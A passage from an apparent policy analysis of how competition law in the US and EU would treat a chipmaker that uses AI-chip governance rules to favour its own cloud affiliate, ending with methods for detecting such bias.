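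On 17 August 2026 the Bundeskartellamt announced a decision, dated 13 August, that makes a set of promises by Apple legally binding. Apple will remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and make the wording and button order of the two prompts more similar. Developers will get up to 4,000 characters, instead of one or two sentences, to explain why they want the data, and may combine Apple's request with their own. An independent trustee will monitor Apple for seven years and mediate in disputes. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to comply, so the new prompts are due around mid-December 2026.

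PPC Land reports that the case ended without a finding that Apple had broken the law. ZAW, the German advertising federation and one of the complainants, claims in *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026) that the authority did find an infringement, and complains that Apple's promises fall short of that finding. The promises cover users in Germany, but Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple va revoir son anti tracker pour iOS*, expects them to reach almost the whole EU.

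Users may not be better off. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated consent requests. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said its aim was only to let people decide freely, not to get more of them to agree.

#### Apple's reply

Apple's main defence is that its own adverts use only data from its direct relationship with customers, while the prompt covers data that companies combine across each other's apps and websites. AppleInsider's *Italy fines Apple 115 million over App Tracking Transparency* sides with Apple, arguing that the company's apps don't show the prompt because they don't track people. Apple said it "strongly disagrees" with the Italian decision and would appeal. It also rejected the German authority's assessment, though it agreed to the changes. German privacy regulators liked the rule as a policy but did not think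 the law required it.

Apple is right that passing a person's data between dozens of unfamiliar companies is riskier than keeping it in one, and that a rule on sharing naturally won't affect a company that doesn't share. But Apple has so much data of its own because it owns the phone's operating system. Its defence also doesn't explain why developers had to ask twice, or why Apple used more alarming words for their requests than for its own.

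A chipmaker could defend a biased rule in much the same way. Suppose chips that pass data to another company's equipment need an extra security check, and Cloud A uses only the chipmaker's equipment. The chipmaker could truthfully say that Cloud A doesn't make these risky transfers. French or Italian officials would probably accept the check in principle, then ask whether a lighter check would be just as safe.

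Steptoe's *Conflicting Rules* notes that Apple was fined heavily for a design flaw it could have fixed fairly easily, even though Europe's privacy regulators are usually strict about consent. A company that expects fines for being too protective might protect people less, which would be worrying for chip security.

### Epic's cases against Apple and Google

American judges have been more willing to accept a protective purpose. In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to its game Fortnite to avoid the commissions that Apple and Google charged. Both companies removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued them. Each case concerned a store owner that made developers use its own payment service, though neither produced a ruling on self-preferencing as such.

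Epic lost most of its case against Apple. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected all its antitrust claims, including its challenge to Apple's ban on other app stores. She found only that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay, and she ordered Apple to allow links to those payment options. An appeals court largely agreed in April 2023. It accepted that Apple's restrictions served security and privacy, and held that Epic had failed to prove that a less restrictive system would work as well.

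In January 2024 Apple began to allow the links, but it charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on purchases that followed and showed a full-screen warning when users tapped one. Its usual commission was 30 per cent, so developers who also had to pay for card processing saved little or nothing. Apple staff had chosen wording for the warning because it sounded scary, according to internal messages. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court for wilfully disobeying her order, banned any commission on such purchases and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges.

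In December 2025 the appeal court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a total ban on commission went too far, and sent the question of a fair rate back to the trial judge. By May 2026, more than four years after the original order, Apple and Epic were still disputing what it allowed Apple to charge. Fortnite was back in Apple's store everywhere except Australia, and Epic was talking of a "final battle", according to MacRumors.

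Epic did much better against Google. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies over Android app distribution and in-app payments. Much of the evidence concerned deals in which Google paid phone makers and game developers to stay with its store. Judge James Donato then ordered Google to carry competing app stores inside its own for three years. Google could check those stores for security, but had to be able to show that the checks were necessary and narrowly designed. Donato also set up a committee of three technical experts to help settle disputes. Epic and Google would each choose one member, and those two would choose the third.

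An appeal court upheld the order in July 2025. That November, Epic and Google jointly asked Donato to replace parts of it with a settlement. He was sceptical at a hearing in January 2026, partly because the companies had also made a business deal worth about $800 million, and he wondered whether that had led Epic to demand less. In March 2026 Google announced lower fees and said it had settled with Epic worldwide.

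That episode shows a risk of relying on one injured company to enforce the law. If Cloud B sued a chipmaker over a biased rule, the chipmaker could offer Cloud B cheap chips to drop the case, and the rule would still apply to smaller clouds.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid such long battles by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies the Commission has designated because they run very large platforms. The Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case, and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Apple challenged its designation and lost in the EU's General Court in July 2026, according to PPC Land.

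Article 6(5) bars a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above similar ones from other companies, and requires it to rank everything on fair and transparent terms. In effect, it turns the Google Shopping ruling into a general ban. The Commission began investigating Google under it in March 2024. A year later, nearly eight years after the shopping fine, it told Google that, in its preliminary view, the search engine still favoured Google's own shopping, hotel and other services.

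Article 6(7) is closer to a chipmaker's situation. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free access to the hardware and software features that its own products use. It may protect the system's integrity, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified.

In March 2025 the Commission specified what Apple had to do under this article. One decision covered nine iPhone features, such as showing notifications on other makers' watches and connecting them to Wi-Fi automatically. A second set out how Apple had to handle developers' requests for access, including when to reply and what to explain. Apple challenged the decisions in court, arguing that they endangered users' privacy and forced it to give away its technology. According to press reports in November 2025, Apple also planned to stop iPhones in the EU from sharing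 saved Wi-Fi networks with its own watches, which would put them on equal terms with competitors' watches by removing a feature.

In January 2026 the Commission started a similar process to specify how Google should give competing AI services the access to Android that Google's Gemini has.

This approach is quicker than a competition case, but it gives outsiders less say. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for preferring private agreements with gatekeepers, and argues that the act never gave other companies a proper role in enforcement. Britain has also chosen negotiation. In February 2026, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for views on promises by Apple and Google to review apps more fairly, and by Apple to better handle requests for access to iPhone features.

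### Applying the rulings to chip rules

In Europe, a real safety purpose would not by itself excuse a chipmaker's unequal terms. Suppose Cloud B had to pass two audits before each large training run, one for the regulator and one for the chipmaker, while Cloud A needed only the regulator's. If one visit could cover both, the reasoning in the French and Italian decisions would count against requiring the chipmaker's audit separately. An American court might expect Cloud B to prove that a single visit would work as well, and Cloud B may not know enough about the chips to do that.

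Self-preferencing would probably be harder to prove against a chip vendor than against Apple. Anyone with an iPhone could compare the two prompts, and Android phones showed what happened without the rule. The extra slowdown from a chip rule might appear only in speed measurements that each cloud keeps private.

The time taken is also a problem:

| Case | Start | First ruling | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
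| Google Shopping | Complaint, November 2009 | Fine, June 2017 | 7 years 7 months |
| Android Auto | Investigation, May 2019 | Fine, April 2021 | About 2 years |
| Epic v. Apple | Lawsuit, August 2020 | Judgment, September 2021 | 13 months |
| Epic v. Google | Lawsuit, August 2020 | Jury verdict, December 2023 | 3 years 4 months |
| Apple's prompt, France | Complaint, October 2020 | Fine, March 2025 | 4 years 5 months |
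| Apple's prompt, Italy | Investigation, May 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| Apple's prompt, Germany | Investigation, June 2022 | Binding promises, August 2026 | 4 years 2 months |

An authority or court can sometimes suspend a rule while it investigates, but the French authority refused to do so for Apple's prompt, and it might hesitate even more over a rule meant to prevent an AI disaster. In the earlier certification example, Cloud B's three-week shutdown ended within four months of the rule's publication, whereas even the fastest case in the table took more than a year to reach a first ruling. Cloud B might eventually win damages, as Idealo did, but its customers would have needed the chips during the shutdown.

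## Would competition law reach a biased chip rule?

Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations and leaves the chipmaker to process the applications. The chipmaker sells nine in ten AI chips and owns a cloud provider, Cloud A. It answers Cloud A within a week but takes six weeks to answer every competing cloud. European competition law would probably apply to this conduct. American law might not, because American judges seldom make a company help its competitors. In either place, the chipmaker could argue that it was only doing what the government required.

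### Monopoly power in America

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on monopolies, allows a company to have a monopoly but not to gain or keep one by unfair means. Cloud B would have to show that the chipmaker has monopoly power in some market and gained or kept it through something other than a better product, business skill or luck.

A 90 per cent market share is normally enough to establish a monopoly. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90 per cent was enough, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and that 33 per cent was certainly not enough. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre graphics processors at roughly 90 per cent in a letter to the company (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Nvidia could reply that the market should also include the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, which would reduce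 its share.

A chipmaker with a smaller share could still have power over customers who have already bought its chips. Kodak did not have a monopoly on photocopiers, but in 1992 the Supreme Court let independent repair firms go to trial over its refusal to sell them spare parts, because owners of Kodak machines couldn't cheaply switch to another brand. Later courts have mostly limited this argument to restrictions that buyers could not have foreseen. A chipmaker that explained its licensing powers in the sales contract would therefore be safer, though buyers who know about the licences may still not foresee that their own will be delayed.

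A bigger difficulty for Cloud B is that the chipmaker's monopoly is in chips, while the delay harms competition between clouds. Under *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), a company that tries to extend its power into a second market breaks section 2 only if there is a dangerous probability that it will monopolise that market. If Cloud A has 5 per cent of the cloud market, Cloud B could lose on this point even if it had an email proving that the chipmaker delayed its licences on purpose.

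Cloud B would have a much stronger case if the chipmaker delayed licences for clouds that also bought another company's chips. In the 1940s the only daily newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, refused advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court ruled against the newspaper in 1951 because it was using its customers' dependence to protect its monopoly. American law is therefore better equipped to deal with a chipmaker that punishes customers for buying from rivals than with one that only wants to enrich an affiliate. Punishing those customers also seems to be the stronger motive for Nvidia.

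### The narrow duty to deal

American companies can usually choose whom they deal with, and courts give monopolists much of the same freedom. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) describes the theory behind this deference, which is that the pursuit of monopoly profits drives innovation and that a mistaken ruling could discourage it.

The exceptions are few and old. Otter Tail, a Midwestern electricity company, refused to sell wholesale power to towns that wanted to replace it as the local supplier. According to a report that the U.S. Department of Justice issued in 2008 and withdrew the next year, the Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail after noting that it had no engineering reason to refuse. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that ran three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner its lift tickets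 even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because ending a profitable arrangement suggested that it would accept short-term losses to weaken a competitor.

Cloud B's complaint looks more like the one that failed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its telephone network with new competitors, and Verizon allegedly filled their orders late to drive away their customers. But Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance didn't show whether it would sacrifice profits to hurt a competitor. The Court also placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2.

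Creighton and Jacobson (2012) recall in the magazine *Antitrust* that *Aspen Skiing* was the key precedent in 1986, but that by 2004 no justice defended it. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a supplier with no duty to deal with competitors need not offer them prices that let them stay in business. A chipmaker with no duty to license could similarly argue that it has no duty to license quickly.

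The federal appeals court for California, where Nvidia is based, applied the *Aspen Skiing* exception strictly in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), a case against another chip company. The exception applies only if the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason was to shut out competition, and it already sells the same thing to similar customers. Cloud B could easily meet the third condition by showing that Cloud A gets the same service in a week. But if the licences are new, there is no earlier arrangement to end, and the chipmaker will always have another conceivable reason for the delay, such as a shortage of reviewers. In slides for a Yale course, Collins (2014) lists discriminatory refusals as an exception, but qualifies this with "perhaps".

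Cloud B's best argument may be that this is not a refusal to deal, because the chipmaker has already sold Cloud B the chips and is now keeping Cloud B from using them. Verizon and the Aspen company withheld something they had not yet sold. No American court seems to have decided such a case about AI chips, so Cloud B could not count on winning.

### Delays built into the product

The chipmaker might instead build the delay into its firmware, for instance by releasing a version that takes five weeks longer to certify clusters containing another company's network cards. It would then call the delay a product design choice, which American judges are even more reluctant to second-guess.

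Courts don't always defer to a company's product design choices, though. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court examined how Microsoft had built its Internet Explorer browser into Windows. Microsoft had left the browser out of the menu for removing programs and had mixed its code with Windows code so that deleting it would damage the system. The court held both choices unlawful because they protected the Windows monopoly and Microsoft gave no good technical reason for them. Windows also sometimes opened Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser. The court did not hold Microsoft liable for that, because Microsoft gave technical reasons that the government failed to rebut.

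A chipmaker could easily give a technical reason for a security check. Under the *Microsoft* approach, Cloud B could still win by showing that the harm to competition outweighed the benefit. In California it might not get the chance to make that argument, because of *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010). Tyco made blood-oxygen monitors and the sensors that clip on to patients. When its patent on the old sensors was about to expire, it launched monitors that worked only with a new kind of sensor, which left makers of cheap copies with fewer machines to supply. The appeals court held that a genuine improvement is lawful however much it hurts competitors, and refused to weigh the benefit against the harm.

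But the court added that a monopolist may not force customers to adopt its new design. Tyco had not done so, because hospitals could keep their old monitors and keep buying cheap sensors. The owner of a governed chip doesn't have that choice if the chip stops working without the update. In *New York v. Actavis* (2015), another appeals court ruled against a drug company that planned to withdraw its old Alzheimer's pill so that patients would have to switch to a new one before cheap copies of the old pill arrived. A mandatory update resembles Actavis's plan more than Tyco's monitor, so describing the delay as product design might protect the chipmaker less than it hoped.

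### Abuse of dominance in Europe

Article 102 suits Cloud B better. Its examples of abuse include giving customers different terms for equivalent transactions, so that some are at a competitive disadvantage. European courts normally presume that a company with at least half of a market is dominant. The harm can also fall in a neighbouring market, as it did when Google favoured its own price-comparison service, so Cloud B would not have to show that Cloud A might monopolise cloud computing.

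Unequal treatment alone is not enough to break competition law. In *MEO* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice required authorities to consider whether different terms could actually distort competition. One extra day of delay might not meet that test, but five extra weeks before every large training run probably would, especially as the chipmaker owns a competitor of the clouds it delayed.

EU and US law differ most when a law already obliges the company to share. Slovak Telekom, like Verizon, had a legal duty to open its lines to competitors, and the European Commission found that it had withheld information about its network and set unfair terms. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that, because of this duty, the Commission did not have to prove that competitors needed the lines to survive. In *Trinko*, the equivalent duty had counted against the competitors. A chip law that required the chipmaker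 to grant licences would therefore help Cloud B's case under EU law but might weaken it under US law.

The chipmaker could still defend the delay with evidence that Cloud B's applications carried more risk. As in the Android Auto ruling, the danger would have to be real, and a lack of staff or of a suitable test would justify only a reasonable wait.

### Chips and the Digital Markets Act

Cloud B would not need much of this argument under the Digital Markets Act, but the Act probably doesn't cover chips. It applies only to listed services, such as search engines, app stores, operating systems, web browsers and cloud computing, and the list doesn't include chips or firmware.

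The act defines an operating system as system software that controls the basic functions of hardware or software and lets applications run on it. Someone could argue that firmware qualifies because it controls a chip's basic functions, but customers' programs run on Linux and the chipmaker's drivers. Size is another obstacle, because a service normally needs 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU before its owner counts as a gatekeeper, and at most a few thousand organisations buy AI chips in bulk. The Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation, but only if its type is on the act's list. Adding chips to the list would take new legislation.

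The act might apply to a chipmaker through its cloud business. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they fell short of the usual thresholds. But the duty most useful to Cloud B, which is to share hardware and software features, applies only to operating systems and voice assistants. Google is already a gatekeeper for Android and search, but that status does not extend to its TPU chips.

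### When the chipmaker blames the state

A company that had no choice has a good defence everywhere. In Europe, article 102 does not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, but it can apply if the company has any choice left. Deutsche Telekom argued that the German regulator had approved what it charged competitors for using its lines. The Court of Justice still upheld its fine in 2010, because Deutsche Telekom could have raised its own retail prices to give those competitors a workable margin.

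In the licensing example, the law requires licences but does not require the chipmaker to spend six weeks on Cloud B's. Deutsche Telekom's excuse would therefore fail in Europe unless a regulator had set the order in which the chipmaker handled licences.

American courts may decline to apply competition law even when a regulator has forbidden the conduct. In *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten banks of making them pay extra for shares in newly listed companies, for example by promising to buy more at higher prices later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that securities law displaced competition law in this field. According to Troutman's *Supreme Court Finds Implied Antitrust Immunity in IPO Laddering Dispute*, the court assumed for the sake of argument that securities law prohibited the conduct and always would. It worried that juries would mistake lawful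 sales practices for unlawful ones, and it noted that the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must consider competition.

The law firm Foley quotes the four factors that the court considered:

- whether a regulator has authority over the conduct
- whether it uses that authority
- whether the two sets of law could give companies conflicting instructions
- whether the conduct is at the heart of what the regulator oversees

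The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit later used the same factors to dismiss a claim against several Wall Street banks over the fees they charged for lending shares. Critics say a regulator's authority over a practice shouldn't displace competition law unless the regulator has approved it.

On these factors, a chipmaker's favouritism should remain open to challenge under most present proposals. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, and the Commerce Department's export staff don't have the job of protecting competition between clouds, as the SEC does between financial firms. An order requiring the chipmaker to answer Cloud A and Cloud B equally fast would not conflict with a rule against smuggling. The answer could change if Congress created a chip regulator that set deadlines for licences and punished late ones.

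Even without full immunity, an active regulator weakens a competition claim. New York's telephone regulator and the Federal Communications Commission had made Verizon pay for its late orders before *Trinko* reached the Supreme Court. LexPlug's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* summarises the court's view that this supervision left little for competition law to add, and that judges are poorly suited to running a complicated sharing scheme. The 1996 act had a clause that kept competition law in force, but the Court read it as preserving existing claims, not creating new ones. Putting the same clause in a chip law would rule out the *Credit Suisse* defence, though the narrow duty to deal would still limit Cloud B's claim.

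A chipmaker could also persuade a regulator to adopt a skewed rule. American competition law has not punished honest lobbying, however selfish the motive, since *Noerr* (1961), a case about railways that campaigned for laws to hurt truckers. That protection doesn't cover private rule-making. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with 230 recruits to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its model code. They won the vote by 394 to 390 but lost in the Supreme Court, even though many local governments routinely turned the code into law. A chipmaker that captured an industry committee on chip rules would run a similar risk. In Europe, misleading a public authority can itself be an abuse, as in *AstraZeneca* (2012), where a drug company misled patent offices to get longer protection for a medicine.

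| Who made the choice that hurt Cloud B? | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The law, leaving the chipmaker no discretion | Little risk | Little risk |
| The chipmaker, under a regulator that polices licence delays | Courts would probably leave it to the regulator | The chipmaker remains exposed |
| The chipmaker, under a regulator that doesn't | Ordinary section 2 tests | The chipmaker remains exposed |
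| A regulator, after lobbying by the chipmaker | Honest lobbying is safe | Risk mainly if the chipmaker misled the regulator |
| The chipmaker alone, through its own terms of sale | Ordinary section 2 tests | The chipmaker remains exposed |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement belongs in the bottom row for now, because no law required Nvidia to impose it on foreign neoclouds. If Nvidia applied the requirement more strictly to some neoclouds than to others, it could not simply blame the Commerce Department.

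### The Justice Department's inquiries

No authority appears to have made a final finding that Nvidia broke competition law. The longest-running American inquiry concerns how it sells chips. Daniel (2024), in *Here's why Nvidia's aggressive sales tactics are in the DOJ's crosshairs*, relays reports that the Justice Department began it in July 2024 after competitors complained. Officials reportedly worried that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. If they proved this, the case would closely resemble the Lorain newspaper's.

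Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the department had sent Nvidia a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, but Nvidia said it had received none. The people Daniel quotes disagreed about Nvidia's conduct. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, had heard complaints from all of Nvidia's competitors but none from its customers, who said only that they wanted a more "balanced supply chain". Jim Keller, who runs a competing chipmaker, thought Nvidia's tactics were legal but said customers often felt pressure to buy its networking equipment to be sure of getting chips. Scott Bickley, a researcher at a technology advisory firm, said that chip companies have always rationed supply and that Nvidia let its biggest customers use their own equipment.

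The inquiry has also covered Nvidia's stakes in other companies, according to Stan. It was still open in November 2026, when Semafor reported that one Justice Department investigation concerned Nvidia directly and focused on competition, as 杨 (2026) relays in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*. The subpoenas Nvidia received shortly afterwards are part of a separate chip-smuggling investigation, in which it is a witness and not a suspect, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

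The allegation closest to self-preferencing is in Warren and Blumenthal's letter. They write that American, EU and British authorities have investigated Nvidia over several practices, including giving companies it partly owns priority for chips. But the only source they cite for this is a newspaper opinion article, so the letter is weak evidence even that an authority investigated this practice.

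Officials are also looking at two of Nvidia's deals. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department has formally asked for information about whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a merger review. Nvidia called the deal an example of the American system working as designed, which doesn't answer that question. The department may struggle to prove its case, since merger law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and Groq still exists. But the senators point to a federal rule that lets authorities ignore the form of a deal if the parties chose it to avoid review.

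Stan reports that, in the case of Hugging Face, officials are asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt competitors. They have not reached a conclusion. The department declined to comment but said it would keep prioritising "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI, which does not suggest it is eager to obstruct Nvidia.

### The French inquiry

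French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during a wider inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case on Nvidia itself. In 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence, which fined Apple over its privacy prompt, published a study warning that the AI industry depended on CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips. In July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said the Nvidia inquiry was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling, according to Stanciuc's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). There seems to have been no decision yet.

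Nvidia may be changing its behavior before any ruling. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) attributes the pause in Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals to worries about competition law.

### The Mellanox conditions and the Arm complaint

Merger reviews let authorities set rules before any harm occurs. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, for $6.9 billion in 2020, China's market regulator approved the purchase on conditions that a company like Cloud B would want. Nvidia had to keep supplying its graphics processors and Mellanox's equipment in China on fair and non-discriminatory terms. It could not force customers to buy the two together, and had to keep each working with other companies' products. Other chipmakers had to get information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of Nvidia getting it. This last condition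 limits Nvidia's early notice, but a 90-day lag would be long enough to ruin Cloud B in the certification example.

In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had not fully complied. Kahn (2025), in *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure*, reports that many observers saw it as a response to American export controls and a way to gain leverage in that week's trade talks. The regulator had opened the case days after Washington tightened those controls, and it did not say in its short announcement which condition Nvidia had broken. If the complaint was about supply, Nvidia could fairly reply that American law had forbidden it to sell its best chips in China. In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed, as part of a trade truce, to end its investigations of American chip companies. The finding is therefore poor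 evidence of how Nvidia behaves, but the conditions show that a regulator can write rules against this kind of favouritism.

The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm for $40 billion. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to hundreds of companies, including some of Nvidia's competitors. The FTC alleged that Nvidia would have the means and the motive to deny or worsen these competitors' access to the designs, and that it would see confidential plans they had shared with Arm. The FTC expected harm in three areas, including processors for cloud data centres. Nvidia had promised to keep licensing Arm's designs openly. It gave up the purchase in February 2022, so no court tested the allegations.

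A policy key would raise nearly the same concerns about access and confidential information as the Arm deal did. The FTC could act against that deal because American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. But if a chipmaker becomes the key holder because its firmware already works that way, there is no merger to review, and Cloud B has to wait until it can show that the chipmaker has misused the key.

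### Legal time and update time

If the rules were updated every three months, a chip would go through many versions of them before most of these cases reached even an interim result.

| Case | From | To | Updates in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Microsoft | Lawsuit, May 1998 | Appeal ruling, June 2001 | 12 |
| French inquiry into Nvidia | Raid, September 2023 | Still open, July 2026 | 11 |
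| Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's conduct | Start, July 2024 | Still open, November 2026 | 9 |
| Nvidia's purchase of Arm | Announcement, September 2020 | FTC complaint, December 2021 | 5 |
| China's Mellanox case | Start, December 2024 | Preliminary finding, September 2025 | 3 |
| European Commission's Broadcom case | Formal opening, June 2019 | Temporary order, October 2019 | 1 |
| New York v. Actavis | Lawsuit, September 2014 | Temporary order, December 2014 | About 1 |

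On a monthly schedule, the French inquiry would already have outlasted 34 updates.

Competition penalties might well deter a chipmaker that expected to get caught, although Bickley expected any fine to be "basically pocket change" for Nvidia by the time the American inquiry ended. The EU can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its yearly worldwide revenue, which for Nvidia would be about $38 billion at the rate it reported in August, though actual fines have been far smaller. A company that wins a private lawsuit under American competition law can collect three times its losses. Cloud B, which lost $69 million in the three-week shutdown in the certification example, could collect $207 million, but the money might come too late to save its customers.

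Temporary orders are the only remedy in the table that is nearly fast enough to keep up with the updates. The Broadcom order is encouraging because Broadcom is also a chipmaker, and the Commission made it drop exclusivity terms in its contracts while the investigation continued. But such orders are rare, and the Commission had not issued one for 18 years before that.

A temporary order might work better against licence delays than against Apple's privacy prompt. The French authority would have had to suspend a measure that protected users. With licence delays, a judge could order the chipmaker to answer applications in the order they arrived and leave the safety rule in force. But to seek that order, Cloud B would first have to find out that Cloud A had waited only a week.

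## How could bias be detected, and what would prevent it?

Cloud B knows how long it waited for its own licence, but only the chipmaker can compare that with Cloud A's wait. Outsiders could check the firmware if the chipmaker published it in a form that allowed it. To check licence decisions, private warnings and inspections, they would need the chipmaker's records, and even those might contain too few decisions to prove anything.

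### Confirming what the chips run

Publishing source code is not enough, because a chip runs a compiled file, which the chipmaker could have compiled from different code. Reproducible builds address this problem. According to Reproducible Builds (2025), a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, instructions and build environment can recreate the file bit by bit. Cloud B could compile the published code, hash the result and check that the hash matches that of the update it received. Without such a match, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS, someone could insert something during the build without changing the source.

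Large projects already work this way. Van Baal-Ilić announced on Debian's news feed that more than 95 per cent of trixie, a version of the Debian operating system, was reproducible on ordinary PC processors. A guarantee processor's firmware should be much smaller, and Petrie and Aarne think its design could be open without revealing trade secrets. But the company that controls the platform has to cooperate. Android users can check the messaging app Signal against its source code, but iPhone users can't, because Apple makes reproducible builds impossible for apps, according to davek in *Binaries Under Doormats*.

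Cloud B would also need to know that the chip itself matched its published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips to check this.

Customers could then trust the published code to reveal any list of exempt chips, though not the reason for a size limit.

Chipmakers have also begun to let outside experts review their firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a review scheme called S.A.F.E. According to Microsoft, AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a published audit under the scheme, for its MI300X chips. NCC Group, which carries out such reviews, says there is no pass or fail. Customers learn only that a review took place and followed a common method. A companion standard from January 2026 adds security requirements for particular devices, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes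 The Data Center Security Picture*. Both schemes are about security, so a reviewer could find nothing wrong with an update that slowed Cloud B by 5 per cent. But the reviewers already have the access and skills to test for unequal treatment, if asked.

### A public log of signed updates

A chipmaker could publish one update and secretly sign another for Cloud A. Chips would accept both because both signatures are genuine. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a defence that Google now uses for its Android apps. Google records every app it releases after 1 May 2026 in a public log that allows additions but no changes. If an app has Google's signature but isn't in the log, Google did not mean to release it, so anyone who finds a "one-off" version knows something is wrong.

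Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains that the log is a tree of hashes. Each entry has a hash, and software combines these hashes repeatedly until one remains at the top. Changing any entry would change the top hash. An inclusion proof shows that a particular version is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten the older entries.

Petrie and Aarne note that a key holder can easily prove it signed an update, but to prove it did not sign one, it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A log could also solve this problem if chips refused any update that came without an inclusion proof. A secret version might exist, but no chip would run it. Customers would still have to compare the top hashes they received, in case the chipmaker showed Cloud A a different log than it showed other customers.

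Davidad wants something similar for flexHEGs, with no secret way to shut down an owner's work. He would require authorities to disclose their policies but let them keep some data confidential, such as the data behind certain security tests. That exception seems necessary, since publishing a test can make it easier to cheat, but it would also make bias easier to hide.

The chipmaker could also log the date of each licence application and decision, with a code in place of the applicant's name. Cloud B could then see that some applicants waited a week while it waited six. But the log would not record a phone call in which a reviewer told Cloud A what to write in its application.

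### Paired tests

Fog found strong evidence against Intel's software by changing only a chip's name. The owner of a chip with attestation can't change its identity, but if the guarantee processor's code is open, a tester can run it in a simulator and enter any identity. The tester would run the same job on the same simulated cluster twice, once with Cloud A's serial numbers and once with Cloud B's. Any difference in the result would have to come from the identity. The test could miss an exemption that applies only to serial numbers the tester didn't try, which is a good reason to read the code as well.

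Submitting the same cluster design under two company names would not reveal a skewed threshold, because a limit of 1,200 chips would apply equally to both. To find one, the tester would keep the name and change the design, for example by raising the number of chips from 1,000 to 1,500 or replacing the chipmaker's network cards with another company's. A different result would not prove bias, since some designs may be riskier, but the chipmaker would have to explain it. The tester would need real machines to check for slowdowns.

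People's decisions are harder to test. Researchers who study discrimination in hiring send employers matching CVs under different names. An auditor could likewise submit the same licence application under two names, but so few companies own 50,000 AI chips that reviewers would probably recognise a fake. A monitor might instead remove the names from real applications before reviewers saw them. This would work only if the technical details didn't identify the applicant.

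### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose an auditor gets the records and wants to know whether affiliates receive their licences faster. Waiting times vary for innocent reasons, with a standard deviation of 8 days, and the auditor wants to be able to detect an average gap of 4 days. The usual standards are a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no gap, and an 80 per cent chance (called the power) of detecting the gap if there is one. The number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

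2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation, d is the gap, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent standards. With s = 8 and d = 4, the auditor needs about 63 decisions from affiliates and 63 from other clouds.

The auditor may never get that many decisions. Suppose the chipmaker has two affiliates and eight other large cloud customers, and each applies once every three months. The affiliates' applications then produce eight decisions a year, so collecting 63 would take almost eight years. If the auditor used all the decisions on the other clouds' applications, which are four times as numerous, about 40 affiliate decisions would be enough, but collecting them would still take five years. By then the chips would have received 20 quarterly updates, and the staff and procedures behind the early decisions might have changed.

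Even 40 decisions might be weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If Cloud A's team always files tidy applications, that alone may explain all 20 of its quick answers.

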